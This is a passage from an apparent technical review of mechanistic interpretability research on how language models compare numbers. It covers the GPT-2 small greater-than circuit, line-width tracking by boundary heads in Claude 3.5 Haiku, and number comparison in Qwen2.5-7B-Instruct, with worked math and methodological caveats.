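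The circuit is also active on prompts that don't call for a larger number. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small predicts numbers above 32, though the war must have started before 1732. It makes the same mistake with spans that begin in a year BC, where the numbers should count down. In both cases the original circuit accounts for over 90% of the behavior, and disrupting its components improves the answers. The circuit is also active on lists of years in random order. The model usually continues short lists with a larger number, but this tendency weakens as the list grows to 20 years.

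GPT-2 small sometimes fails to use the circuit when it would help. It completes "1732 is smaller than 17" with 32, apparently using different components. Given a list of decreasing years, it predicts years both before and after the last one. The circuit therefore seems to respond to wording that resembles a range or a sequence, rather than to the size relation the sentence describes. Hanna and colleagues place it between memorization and a general ability to compare numbers.

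### What transcoders add

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied one to MLP 10, using 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The results confirmed that MLP 10 matters and that head 9.1 supplies it with the start year. Hanna and colleagues had traced MLP 10's input mostly to MLPs 8 and 9, so the results also suggest a more direct route from head 9.1 to MLP 10.

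The transcoder's most variable features respond to start years within certain ranges and raise the years that follow, much like the neurons in the worked example. When fewer than 24 units were kept and the rest of MLP 10 was set to zero, features preserved more of the behavior than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all endings about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP.

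*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It selected influential features with an attribution graph for one prompt with start year 1711, then examined them across about 100 start years. Some of the strongest features again favored larger endings, but they depended much less on the start year than the neurons in the first account. One feature in layer 8 raises endings above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of when the war began. It would favor 62 even if the war began in 1790, so on its own it behaves more like a fixed threshold than a comparator.

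Other features were very narrow. One affected the endings only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One favored small endings, which works against the task. Several had little to do with size. One of these raised even endings after odd start years and was also active in text just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another favored multiples of 5.

The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table but could also be pieces of one smoothly varying quantity, so they don't show how GPT-2 small itself does the task. Choosing features from one prompt probably also affected the results, since a feature that always favors endings above 12 looks useful when the start year is 11. Goodfire acknowledges that combining several prompts might have removed some distractors. It also found that a feature's effect on the year endings often didn't match the ordinary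 text that activated it most, which makes the labels less certain.

### A closer look at the attention heads

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside the heads that carry the start year. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrix that combines a head's queries and keys into terms that each add to the attention score. They then trained a mask to keep as few terms as possible, across heads and MLPs, while preserving GPT-2 small's output. The mask removed over 95% of the terms. The output probabilities stayed fairly close to the original, but the exact-match score was only 0.33, a strict measure when dozens of endings may be valid.

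In head 9.1, several terms pick out the start year. One gave the year's last two digits the highest score of any token on 100% of prompts, and another did so on 99.8%. A third did so on 90.9%, but the mask removed it, so a term can score the right token highest without being needed. Head 6.9 relies much more on a single term, which scored the start year highest on every prompt and gave it an average score more than twice that of any other term reported for the head. Head 5.5 has several terms with largely the same function.

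This agrees with the first account that these heads locate the start year, and adds that their redundancy differs. It doesn't show that the heads compare numbers. Ahmad and colleagues describe head 6.9 as performing "numerical discrimination", but queries and keys only determine where a head attends. Every prompt follows the same template, so the terms could pick out the year by its position or the words around it, regardless of its value. The researchers tested the causal effect of individual terms only on a different task, involving gendered pronouns.

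Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the connections between components without patching, by splitting each component's input into contributions from earlier components and ranking them. They tested four of Hanna and colleagues' claims, each naming a group of sources for some part of the circuit. After they set aside the embedding and layer 0, which contribute heavily to almost everything, the highest-ranked member of each group had a median rank in the top four. Some individual links ranked low, such as head 8.8, which was 31st of 60 among the contributors to MLP 8. A contribution isn't necessarily a cause, but the groups look better established than the individual connections.

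*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the circuit to evaluate AI agents that do interpretability work, and it includes an eighth head, 6.1. Hanna and colleagues needed that head only for the rising list of years.

Results from other methods and models are less consistent. *Beyond Patching* (2026) attributes greater-than in GPT-2 small mainly to two attention heads, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects of patching the MLPs. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, it attributes the task to five heads and a late MLP component that also helps with subject-verb agreement. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave a similar year prompt to three models with about a billion active parameters each, and disabled the five heads in each model whose attention best fit the task. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but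 by only 5 in OLMoE 1B-7B and 1 in OLMo 1B. Attention to the right token was therefore a good guide to which heads mattered only in Pythia 1B.

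## Comparing by alignment in attention: how near the end of the line is

GPT-2 small doesn't have to combine two encoded numbers, because every possible ending is already among its logits, but Claude 3.5 Haiku does have to when it works out how much room is left on a line. It encodes the number of characters so far at the current token and the line width at an earlier line break, and it combines the two in an attention score. A few heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, attend most strongly to the earlier line break when the count is a set distance below the width, so the strength of their attention indicates how near the end of the line is.

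### The width stored at a line break

The line width must be at least the length of each finished line, but too small for the next word to have fit on that line. The aluminum prompt has two finished lines, of 49 and 47 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "the", would have brought the first line to 53 characters, so the width must be between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. The third line already has 42 characters, which leaves room for seven to ten more. "aluminum." needs ten, including the space before it, so it would fit only if the width were exactly 52.

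At line-break tokens, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to the line's width, measured as the number of characters since the previous line break. These features cover overlapping ranges of widths, much as the count features do for counts. The heads that compute the width are partly different from those that count characters in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines lines of different lengths. It might take the longest, or average the last few with more weight on recent ones.

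The researchers hadn't expected to find the width only at line breaks. In their first attribution graph, information from the previous line break fed directly into the features that predict a new one. They then used Kamath and colleagues' method to split the attention score into pairs of features. The strongest key-side feature indicated that the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long, and the strongest query-side feature indicated a current count of 35 to 50.

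### Lining up two circles

A simplified version with two dimensions shows how a head can use such codes to measure distance. Place each character count $i$ on a circle, at an angle of $\omega i$ radians, and each line width $k$ on the same circle:

$$v_i = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i), \qquad v_k = (\cos \omega k,\ \sin \omega k)$$

If a head took the dot product of these vectors directly, the score would be highest at $i = k$, when the line is already full. To respond earlier, the head can first rotate the count forward by the equivalent of $\delta$ characters. The rotation matrix is

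$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega\delta & -\sin \omega\delta \\ \sin \omega\delta & \cos \omega\delta \end{pmatrix}$$

and it moves every count by the same amount, so that $R v_i = v_{i+\delta}$. The score is then

$$(R v_i)\cdot v_k = \cos\omega(i+\delta)\cos\omega k + \sin\omega(i+\delta)\sin\omega k = \cos\big(\omega(i+\delta-k)\big)$$

This is highest when $k - i = \delta$, which means that exactly $\delta$ characters remain.

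Suppose that $\omega = 0.1$, $\delta = 5$ and $k = 50$. At a count of 30, the score is $\cos(-1.5)$, or 0.07. It rises to 1 at a count of 45 and falls to $\cos(0.5)$, or 0.88, at 50. To turn these scores into attention, suppose also that the head multiplies them by 8 and that the only other token has a score of 6. The softmax then gives these weights:

| Character count | Characters remaining | Cosine | Attention to the line break |
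|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.88 | 74% |
| 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.88 | 74% |

The score depends only on the difference between the count and the width, so it passes the equal-shift test. A count of 65 with a width of 70 also gives a score of 1, and the head needs no separate setting for each width. But the attention is the same with ten characters remaining as with none, because a single head of this kind only tests for a match at an offset. The model needs more information to distinguish a difference above that offset from one below it.

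### The twist in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To see whether a real head does this, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each line width up to 150, as they had for each character count. Each probe gives a vector for one value. They multiplied the count vectors by a boundary head's query matrix and the width vectors by its key matrix, then measured how closely the resulting vectors aligned.

In the residual stream, the count and width vectors were most similar when the two values were equal, but even then their cosine similarity was only about 0.25, so the two codes lie largely in different directions. In the boundary head's query-key space, the highest similarity was close to 1, and it occurred where the count was slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this rearrangement a twist. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. This control matters because projecting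 vectors into a head's query-key space, which has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, can make them more similar by chance.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors and anything else that contributes to the attention score, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the head attends to the line break. Kamath and colleagues point out that some models use rotary position embeddings, which adjust queries and keys according to where the tokens are, so scores depend partly on information absent from the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the attention itself and found that it peaked at particular distances from the end of the line, as the alignment of the probes had predicted. This agreement is the best evidence for the twist.

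The same head works for different separators as well as different widths. Its query and key matrices determine when it attends, while a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies. The distance measurement can therefore stay the same whether lines end in single line breaks, double line breaks or vertical bars.

### Three heads for one distance

A boundary head passes on its measurement through the size of its output. When it attends more to the line break, it copies more of the same information, so its output moves along nearly a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found that one boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, as expected from a response that peaks at about 11, halfway between them.

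A second head with a different offset resolves the ambiguity. In the circle example, a head with $\delta = 11$ gives a score of $\cos(0.6)$, or 0.83, with either 5 or 17 characters remaining. A head with $\delta = 5$ gives 1 with 5 remaining and 0.36 with 17, so the two scores together distinguish the distances.

Gurnee and colleagues examined three boundary heads in one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their responses peak at different distances and overlap, covering the range near the end of the line. The output of each head changes most over different distances:

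| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

These ranges are more informative than the positions of the peaks, because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. In the circle example with $\delta = 5$, going from 5 characters remaining to 6 lowers the score by only 0.005, while going from 19 to 20 lowers it by 0.10. A head can therefore be most useful for telling apart distances well away from the one it responds to most.

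This may also explain why some heads have unexpected offsets. In another set of three boundary heads, one shifts the count toward larger widths, one leaves the two codes aligned, and one shifts the count toward smaller widths. The third would respond most to a line that had already run past its limit, so its response would keep rising until the line was full, which would help distinguish the last few distances.

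The outputs of the three heads add up to a curve in two dimensions, with the distances spaced fairly evenly along it. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in this code for the characters remaining. The code covers a much smaller range than the character count does, so it needs fewer dimensions. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must be others to give the code its curvature. They then found sets of about three in several layers, with similar offsets in each set.

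### Changing the estimate of characters remaining

Gurnee and colleagues tested this two-dimensional subspace in the same two ways as the character count. Deleting it made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the estimate at the last token of the aluminum prompt, again by swapping mean vectors. Raising it from eight to ten or more should make "aluminum." appear to fit. Changing it did affect how strongly the model predicted a line break.

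The second test left the character count and line width unchanged. If later layers had compared those two quantities again instead of using the estimate, the edit would have had no effect. It did have one, which suggests that the model computes the characters remaining once and then uses the result. The test doesn't show that the boundary heads are the only source of that result. The evidence linking these heads to it is their attention and the part of their output that falls in this subspace.

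About a third of the way through the model, features respond to particular distances from the end of the line, regardless of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells in mammals' brains, which fire when the animal is a certain distance from a wall. Later layers combine these features with the length of the next word to decide whether that word fits on the line.

The distance remains useful after a line break. Other features indicate how many characters were left when the previous line ended. If eight were left, the next word was probably too long for that space, so it is less likely to be very short.

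### Could a straight code do the same?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code would not work here, because a head could only multiply the two values. That is true if the query and the key have just one coordinate each. But as in the earlier comparison of 7 with 9, a constant coordinate lets the head subtract instead. If the query contains $(i, 1)$ and the key contains $(k, 1)$, a bilinear score can take the form

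$$s = \alpha\,ik + \beta\,i + \gamma\,k + \eta$$

With $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = -1$ and $\eta = \delta$, the score becomes $i - k + \delta$. It is positive when fewer than $\delta$ characters remain and negative when more remain, which gives the head a usable threshold.

Kamath and colleagues found constants of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a constant term on the query side gives some heads a general tendency to attend to names. The constant on the key side can't be present on every token, because the head would then add $i$ to every token's score and the softmax would cancel it out. A coordinate that distinguishes line breaks from other tokens would work.

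Several heads of this kind could together estimate the distance to the end of the line. Suppose three heads have thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 characters remaining. With eight remaining, the second and third heads would be on and the first would be off, which places the distance between 5 and 10. The argument from multiplication therefore doesn't prove that a transformer needs curved codes to find the end of a line. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses them is the measured alignment of its two curves.

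### What the curve adds

A curved code has an advantage when the text contains several line breaks. Suppose one earlier line has 50 characters and another, at the end of a paragraph, has only 12. With a current count of 45 and an offset of 5, the straight code gives the longer line a score of 0 and the shorter one a score of 38. The head would attend almost entirely to the short line, which is a poor guide to the width, unless something else lowered its score. The circular code gives the longer line a score of 1 and the shorter one a score of −0.79. Its score peaks at a chosen difference, so a very short line doesn't get the highest score just because it is short.

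The curve also keeps scores comparable across different widths. The normalization before each layer makes this difficult for a straight code, because it shrinks long vectors. Suppose again that each character adds 1 to a vector whose other parts have length 10, and let those other parts supply the constant coordinate. After the vectors are scaled to length 1, the part of the score that measures the difference is

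$$\frac{10\,(i-k)}{\lVert x_q\rVert\,\lVert x_k\rVert}$$

where the lengths in the denominator are those before scaling. For a count of 45 and a width of 50, this is −0.021. For 145 and 150 it is −0.0023, about nine times smaller, although five characters remain in both cases. Vectors on a circle all have the same length, so both cases give the same score.

A single circle also produces false matches because it repeats. With $\omega = 0.1$, a full turn takes about 63 characters. For a width of 150 and an offset of 5, the score is correctly 1 at a count of 145, but it is also almost 1 at a count of 82. Reducing $\omega$ to 0.04 makes a full turn take 157 characters and removes the false match, but the peak becomes so broad that the score is still 0.98 five characters away from it.

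Using both circles solves most of this problem. If the head averages the two circles' scores, the false match at 82 drops to 0.09, while the true match at 145 stays at 1. The ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count also appear in the scores of its boundary heads, but Gurnee and colleagues note that the softmax suppresses them. If a true match has a score of 1 and a ripple has a score of 0.2, multiplying both by 8 before the softmax gives the true match about 600 times as much weight.

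For the comparison to work, the head has to move every count forward by the same number of characters at once. In mathematical terms, there must be a single matrix $T$ for which

$$T v_i = v_{i+\delta}$$

holds for every count. With two circles, $T$ rotates the first by $0.1\delta$ radians and the second by $0.04\delta$. Most curves don't allow this. If low counts were 6 degrees apart on a circle and high counts only 3 degrees apart, moving five characters would mean turning 30 degrees in one place and 15 in another, which no single rotation can do. Gurnee and colleagues show that evenly spaced codes built from cosine waves always have such a matrix. The curved codes from their simulation of attracting and repelling points generally don't, even though those codes have the same ripples. Keeping nearby counts similar and distant ones separate is therefore not enough to explain the boundary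 heads.

The real curve meets this condition only approximately, because it represents the count more coarsely on long lines. The offset that Gurnee and colleagues report for each boundary head is therefore an average across counts.

Some evidence suggests that the circle is a reasonable simplification in other models too. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the counting experiments on openly available models, using lines of 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for successive counts turned in the same direction at 99% of steps when plotted along their first two principal components. A straight-line fit to the angle gave one full turn per 155 characters, so the circle didn't repeat within a line. T-Tech did not look for boundary heads in these models. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked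 for twisting in other tasks, but it measured how a head's query matrix rearranges one curve, which doesn't test whether two curves line up.

### Visual illusions

In the "@@" test, a code marker drew counting heads away from the previous line break, which changed the quantities that the boundary heads compare. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. Without the insertion, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the line break in the aluminum prompt a probability of 0.79.

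They inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same positions, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that substantially disrupted this prediction included "@@", ">>", "}}", "||" and ";|". Half of the 180 pairs repeated one character and half combined two different ones, with no clear difference between the two kinds.

Alignment in attention may explain why a miscount would stop the model from breaking the line. The distracted heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, so they may help to compute the width. If they started counting at "@@" instead, the stored width would be too small. The current line would then seem to have run past its limit, but a boundary head responds to a particular difference between the count and the width. In the circle example with an offset of 5, a count of 42 and a mistaken width of 20 give a score of −0.90, so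 the head would hardly attend to the line break. A head that used the straight code would give a score of 27 and signal strongly that the line was full.

The results of the 180 insertions have another possible explanation. Symbols such as "}}" are common in code, where lines don't usually break at a fixed width, so they might make a line break less likely by changing what kind of text the model predicts. The shift in attention would then be only a side effect.

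A second experiment makes this less plausible. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter, so the answer no longer depended on whether the model expected a line break. Inserting "@@" into one of them could still change the answer, regardless of the order of the choices. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model correctly chose the alternative. We would expect this if the model measured the text from "@@" onward and ignored what came before.

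## Comparing by addition: whether a word fits and which number is larger

After Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates how many characters remain on a line, it must compare that estimate with the length of the next word. Both quantities are available at the same token, and the model can combine them by adding their vectors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does much the same to find the larger of two numbers, after an attention head copies the first number to the second number's token.

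### Two directions and a straight boundary

Let $r$ be the number of characters remaining and $w$ the length of the next word, including the space before it. Suppose each has its own direction, $e_r$ and $e_w$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The residual stream then contains the sum

$$x = r\,e_r + w\,e_w$$

Each quantity keeps its own coordinate. All the possible sums lie in a plane, and the straight line $w = r$ divides the words that fit from those that are too long. A dot product with $e_w - e_r$ gives the margin:

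$$(e_w - e_r)\cdot x = w - r$$

If a line has eight characters left and the next word needs ten, the margin is 10 − 8 = 2, so the word doesn't fit and the line should break. A word that needs four, such as "tin" with its space, has a margin of 4 − 8 = −4 and fits. A word that needs exactly eight has a margin of 0 and also fits, so the cutoff should lie between 0 and 1.

The directions don't have to be exactly at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the margin along a reading direction of length 1 is

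$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}\;(w-r)$$

The factor in front is 0.71 at right angles and 0.22 when $c$ is 0.9, which makes the margin about three times as vulnerable to noise. At $c = 1$ the margin disappears because both quantities share one direction, and the sum is 18 whether the line has eight characters left and the word needs ten or the other way around. Opposite directions ($c = -1$) would give the largest margin, but the model could not read either quantity separately. Right angles keep both quantities readable with a modestly smaller margin.

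### Break predictors and break suppressors

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a late one that Gurnee and colleagues call a break predictor. It activates when the next word would not fit on the line, raising the logit of the line break and lowering that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature for being near the end of the line, and the second of these depends on the boundary heads. In the simple example, the break predictor behaves roughly like $\text{ReLU}(w - r)$, which is 2 for "aluminum." and 0 for "tin".

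Claude 3.5 Haiku also has break suppressors, features that lower the logit of the line break when the next word only just fits. With eight characters left, such a feature might respond to a word that needs seven but not to one that needs two. Being near the end of the line may already favor a break, in which case the suppressors would cancel that tendency when the word still fits. With plenty of room, there would be little to cancel. A single cutoff on the space left after the word can't produce this response, because the feature must be inactive both when the word is too long and when it fits easily.

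Each type includes several features, some of which affect more than the line break. Gurnee and colleagues describe one feature that mainly promotes the break and another that mainly suppresses it, and both also lower the logits of longer tokens. This makes sense because the model may be wrong about which word comes next, and any word that continues the line has to fit on it.

### The separating plane in Claude 3.5 Haiku

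To find the geometry behind these features, Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining, from 1 to 15, and separately for each length of the next token, also from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces and were only moderately curved. The researchers then added every vector from one set to every vector from the other. In the first three principal components of these sums, a plane separated the cases where the line should break from those where it should continue.

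The paper gives the condition for a line break as $i - j \ge 0$, where $i$ is the number of characters remaining and $j$ is the length of the next token. By those definitions, the word fits when $i - j \ge 0$, and the line should break when $i - j < 0$. It should therefore break before "aluminum." (8 − 10 = −2) but not before "tin" (8 − 4 = 4).

The separation is clean partly because of how the researchers constructed the points. If two codes are nearly straight and orthogonal, sums of their averages will separate neatly whether or not individual activations do. Real text is a stricter test, and there the same plane reached an AUC of 0.91. This means that if we pick one place where a line break belongs and one where it doesn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure includes easy cases, such as a short word with plenty of room, so it doesn't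 measure how well the plane handles a word that is one character too long.

Some of the errors may come from the labels. Gurnee and colleagues used the length of the word that actually came next as the label, but that isn't always the word Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted. If the model predicts "tin" and the text continues with "aluminum.", its activations can correctly represent a short word and still be scored as wrong.

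The causal evidence for this step is also weaker than for the earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues edited the estimate of characters remaining, but they don't report moving activations across the plane, which would test more directly whether the model uses this boundary.

### Long words and uncertain words

The plane compares the space left with the length of the next token, but the whole word has to fit. Suppose the period in "aluminum." is a separate token, so the next token needs nine characters and the period needs one more. With exactly nine characters left, the next token would fit but the word with its period would not. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have some further mechanism for words of several tokens, which they couldn't identify. Some of the break predictors also activate on zero-width tokens that only mark the following token as capitalized, if that following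 token would be too long. This hints that the model looks beyond the next token.

Another difficulty is that several next words are often plausible. Suppose the model gives "aluminum." a probability of 60% and "tin" 40%, with eight characters left on the line. The ideal prediction is then a 60% chance of a line break and a 40% chance of "tin". A model that tested only its most likely word would put nearly all the probability on the break. To get the ideal result, it would have to move the probability of every overlong word to the line break and keep the other probabilities the same. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by comparing its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two distributions were quite different, so it doesn't seem to.

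In open models, researchers have mostly studied the character count rather than this final step. T-Tech found that GPT-2 models predicted a line break where one belonged 12–20% of the time, and Gemma 2 models 71–78% of the time. That measure doesn't penalize early breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) counted them in Llama 3.1 8B, on lines of up to 300 characters. The model's first predicted break came too early, when the next word would still have fit, 33.9% of the time. On average, the first predicted break missed the target width by 13.5 characters.

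Fine-tuning on line breaking reduced the average miss to 4.6 characters, but 29.9% of first breaks were still too early. Todd and colleagues also trained a version only to bring its character count closer to an ideal helix, with no training on its output, and the average miss fell to 7.3 characters. Copying just the improved helix back into the original model reduced the miss only from 13.5 to 12.9, so something besides a cleaner count must account for most of the improvement. It could include a better comparison with the next word, but their experiments don't isolate that step.

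### Asking Qwen for the larger number

Hindupur and colleagues traced a comparison by addition in more detail and tested the plane directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a short instruction about the answer format, the example "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12." and then a question such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

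To study the geometry, the researchers recorded activations for 2,000 ordered pairs: 1,000 random pairs and their reversals. The two numbers in each pair had different first digits. Because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the researchers could identify the chosen number from the first token of the answer.

Their interventions rely on the model working out the position of the larger number before it writes the number. For example, they ran the model on 99 and 61, then copied an activation from that run into a run on 12 and 61. The model answered 12. The copied activation carried the information that the first number was larger, so the model wrote the first number in its current prompt, even though it was the smaller one. This is a demanding test because carrying over the number 99 itself could not produce the answer 12.

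### Copying the first number to the second

Patching a single direction, $u$, at the first number's token, after layer 13, is enough to change the answer, even though the representations of the numbers there lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues found $u$ with distributed alignment search, training on 128 examples and testing on 400 others. A second training run gave almost the same direction (cosine 0.99).

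Head 14 in layer 14 then copies the first number to the second number's token. It attends to the first number regardless of its value, so unlike a boundary head it doesn't compare anything through its attention. It also changes the direction along which the number lies, from $u$ to a new direction $v_1$. The second number lies along $v_2$, and the cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is only −0.08, whereas $u$ and $v_2$ are more closely aligned. If the head copied the number without changing its direction, the two numbers would therefore be harder to tell apart after addition. The sum is

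$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ rise with them but not in equal steps.

The table gives the share of the 400 test examples in which copying each activation led the model to begin with the intended digit. The two runs differed in the first number for one column and in the second number for the other.

| Copied activation | First number differs | Second number differs |
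|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, after layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Direction $u$ at the first number | 94.0% | – |
| $v_1$ in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
| $v_1$ in the residual stream before layer 14's MLP | 71.0% | – |
| $v_2$ at the second number | 0% | 79.0% |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$, copied separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane containing $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

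Copying the plane has almost the same effect as copying the whole state at the second number, although the plane covers only two of 3,584 dimensions. As expected, $v_1$ has no effect when only the second number differs, and $v_2$ has none when only the first differs. Head 14 probably isn't the only source of information about the first number, because copying $v_1$ from its output works 46% of the time, while copying the same direction from the full residual stream works 71% of the time.

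Hindupur and colleagues also moved activations around the plane by setting the two coordinates to those of chosen numbers, using one value for each first digit. They then measured how often the model named the first number. The answer changed mainly when they moved activations across the boundary and much less when they moved them along it. This is roughly what the equal-shift criterion requires if shifts are measured in the network's own units. They fit the number codes with logarithmic curves, and on a logarithmic scale the shift that takes 20 to 40 takes 30 to 60, not 50.

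### Local comparisons in layer 14, a global one in layer 15

Hindupur and colleagues found that the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 perform the nonlinear step that turns the margin into a decision. These MLPs have 37,888 neurons in total. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the effect of patching the plane, and selected the 12 neurons, six in each layer, that ranked in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did.

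To test these 12 neurons, the researchers patched the plane again but froze the neurons at the values they had without the patch. The patch then succeeded significantly less often, which suggests that the plane's effect depends at least partly on these neurons. Hindupur and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a plot, alongside a control in which they froze 12 random neurons.

The neurons in layer 14 mostly respond to limited ranges of numbers. Neuron 9459 detects that the second number is larger, but only within a certain region of the plane. Neuron 6150 picks out a region without comparing the numbers inside it. The selected neurons in layer 15 combine these outputs and are fully comparator neurons: across the whole range, their output is positive when the second number is larger and negative when it is smaller.

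The local responses come from the gated neurons in Qwen's MLPs. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ and $h$, and multiplies them after passing $g$ through a nonlinear function:

$$\text{output} = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\; h$$

When $g$ is well above zero, the output is close to $g\,h$, and when $g$ is well below zero, it is close to 0. Suppose $g = y_2 - 50$ and $h = y_2 - y_1$. If $y_1 = 30$ and $y_2 = 60$, the output is about 10 × 30 = 300, and if $y_1 = 80$ and $y_2 = 60$, it is about 10 × (−20) = −200. The sign shows which number is larger, but this neuron makes the comparison only if $y_2$ is above 50. If $y_1 = 30$ and $y_2 = 40$, $g$ is −10 and the output is only about −0.005.

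A second neuron with $g = 50 - y_2$ would cover the lower range, giving about 10 × 10 = 100 for 30 and 40. A neuron in the next layer that added the two outputs would get the right sign for every value of the second number except 50, where both gates are zero. Neurons with other cutoffs could cover that case.

Several of the layer-15 neurons write to a single direction in the residual stream. The value along this direction is roughly one of two, depending on whether the larger number comes first or second. When a direction was fitted on cases where the first number differed, copying the value along it succeeded in all 400 cases of this kind, but in only 65.5% of cases where the second number differed. The answer may therefore not lie entirely along one direction.

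### Why compare locally at all?

It isn't obvious why the model should compare numbers region by region if a straight line separates the two answers. Hindupur and colleagues explain how gated neurons produce local responses, but don't show that the comparison needs local responses. In principle, it doesn't, because two gated neurons with $h$ held constant can closely approximate the pair of ReLU neurons described earlier.

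One possible reason is that the true boundary bends slightly. Pairs of equal numbers lie at the points $(f_1(y), f_2(y))$, which form a straight line only if the model encodes both numbers on the same scale, up to stretching and shifting. Hindupur and colleagues showed the straight boundary on pairs with different first digits, most of which are far enough apart that a small bend wouldn't matter. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also answers correctly for 48 and 49. A set of local comparisons could follow a bend that a single straight cutoff would miss. Testing this would require measuring the boundary on pairs that differ by only one or two.

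### What the learned directions can establish

Distributed alignment search can give false positives even when it learns only a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network in which one hidden unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along a direction that combines the two turns a change in the first unit into a change in the second. The output then changes as expected, but through a pathway that is normally dormant.

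One way to check a learned direction is to compare the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part moves the output by +3 and the whole state moves it by +1, the rest must move it by about −2. They found that when a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, much of the excess comes from training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. Hindupur and colleagues used an objective of this kind, and their direction $u$ succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the whole state at the same token.

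This is a reason to be cautious about $u$, but the comparison isn't quite a fair test. Tanyel and Ayvaz consider patches that should reproduce the answer from the run that supplied the activation. Here the patch should instead produce the number at the same position in the new prompt. The whole state also carries information about the old number's digits, which can interfere. When Hindupur and colleagues copied the whole state for 96 into a prompt with 20 and 46, the model answered 26, combining the first digit of 20 with the last digit of 96.

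The evidence for the plane is stronger. The plane's effect stays just below that of the whole state, so there is no excess to explain. $v_2$ is also a principal component, which the researchers didn't train to change the answer. The attention pattern of head 14 and the responses of the comparator neurons also fit the account, and neither depends on a learned direction.

Hindupur and colleagues chose a principal component for $v_2$ because a direction learned at that point partly encoded which number was larger, not just the second number. This is a little surprising, since it means some information about the result is present before head 14 does its copying. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may therefore begin the comparison earlier, or have another way to make it. They don't claim that the pathway they found is necessary.

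They also traced the full pathway only for two-digit numbers. For three-digit numbers, they repeated the search for number directions but not the neuron analysis. Two searches for $u$ agreed less closely (cosine 0.82) and succeeded 86% and 80% of the time.

### Three numbers and a running flag

With three numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't simply wait until the end of the list and compare them all. At the second and third numbers, it stores a flag for whether that number is the largest so far:

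$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t = \max(y_1,\dots,y_t)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first number is always the largest so far, so it needs no comparison. The position of the largest number is then the last one with a flag of 1:

| List | Flags | Largest number |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 1, 1, 1 | Third |
| 30, 70, 50 | 1, 1, 0 | Second |
| 70, 30, 50 | 1, 0, 0 | First |

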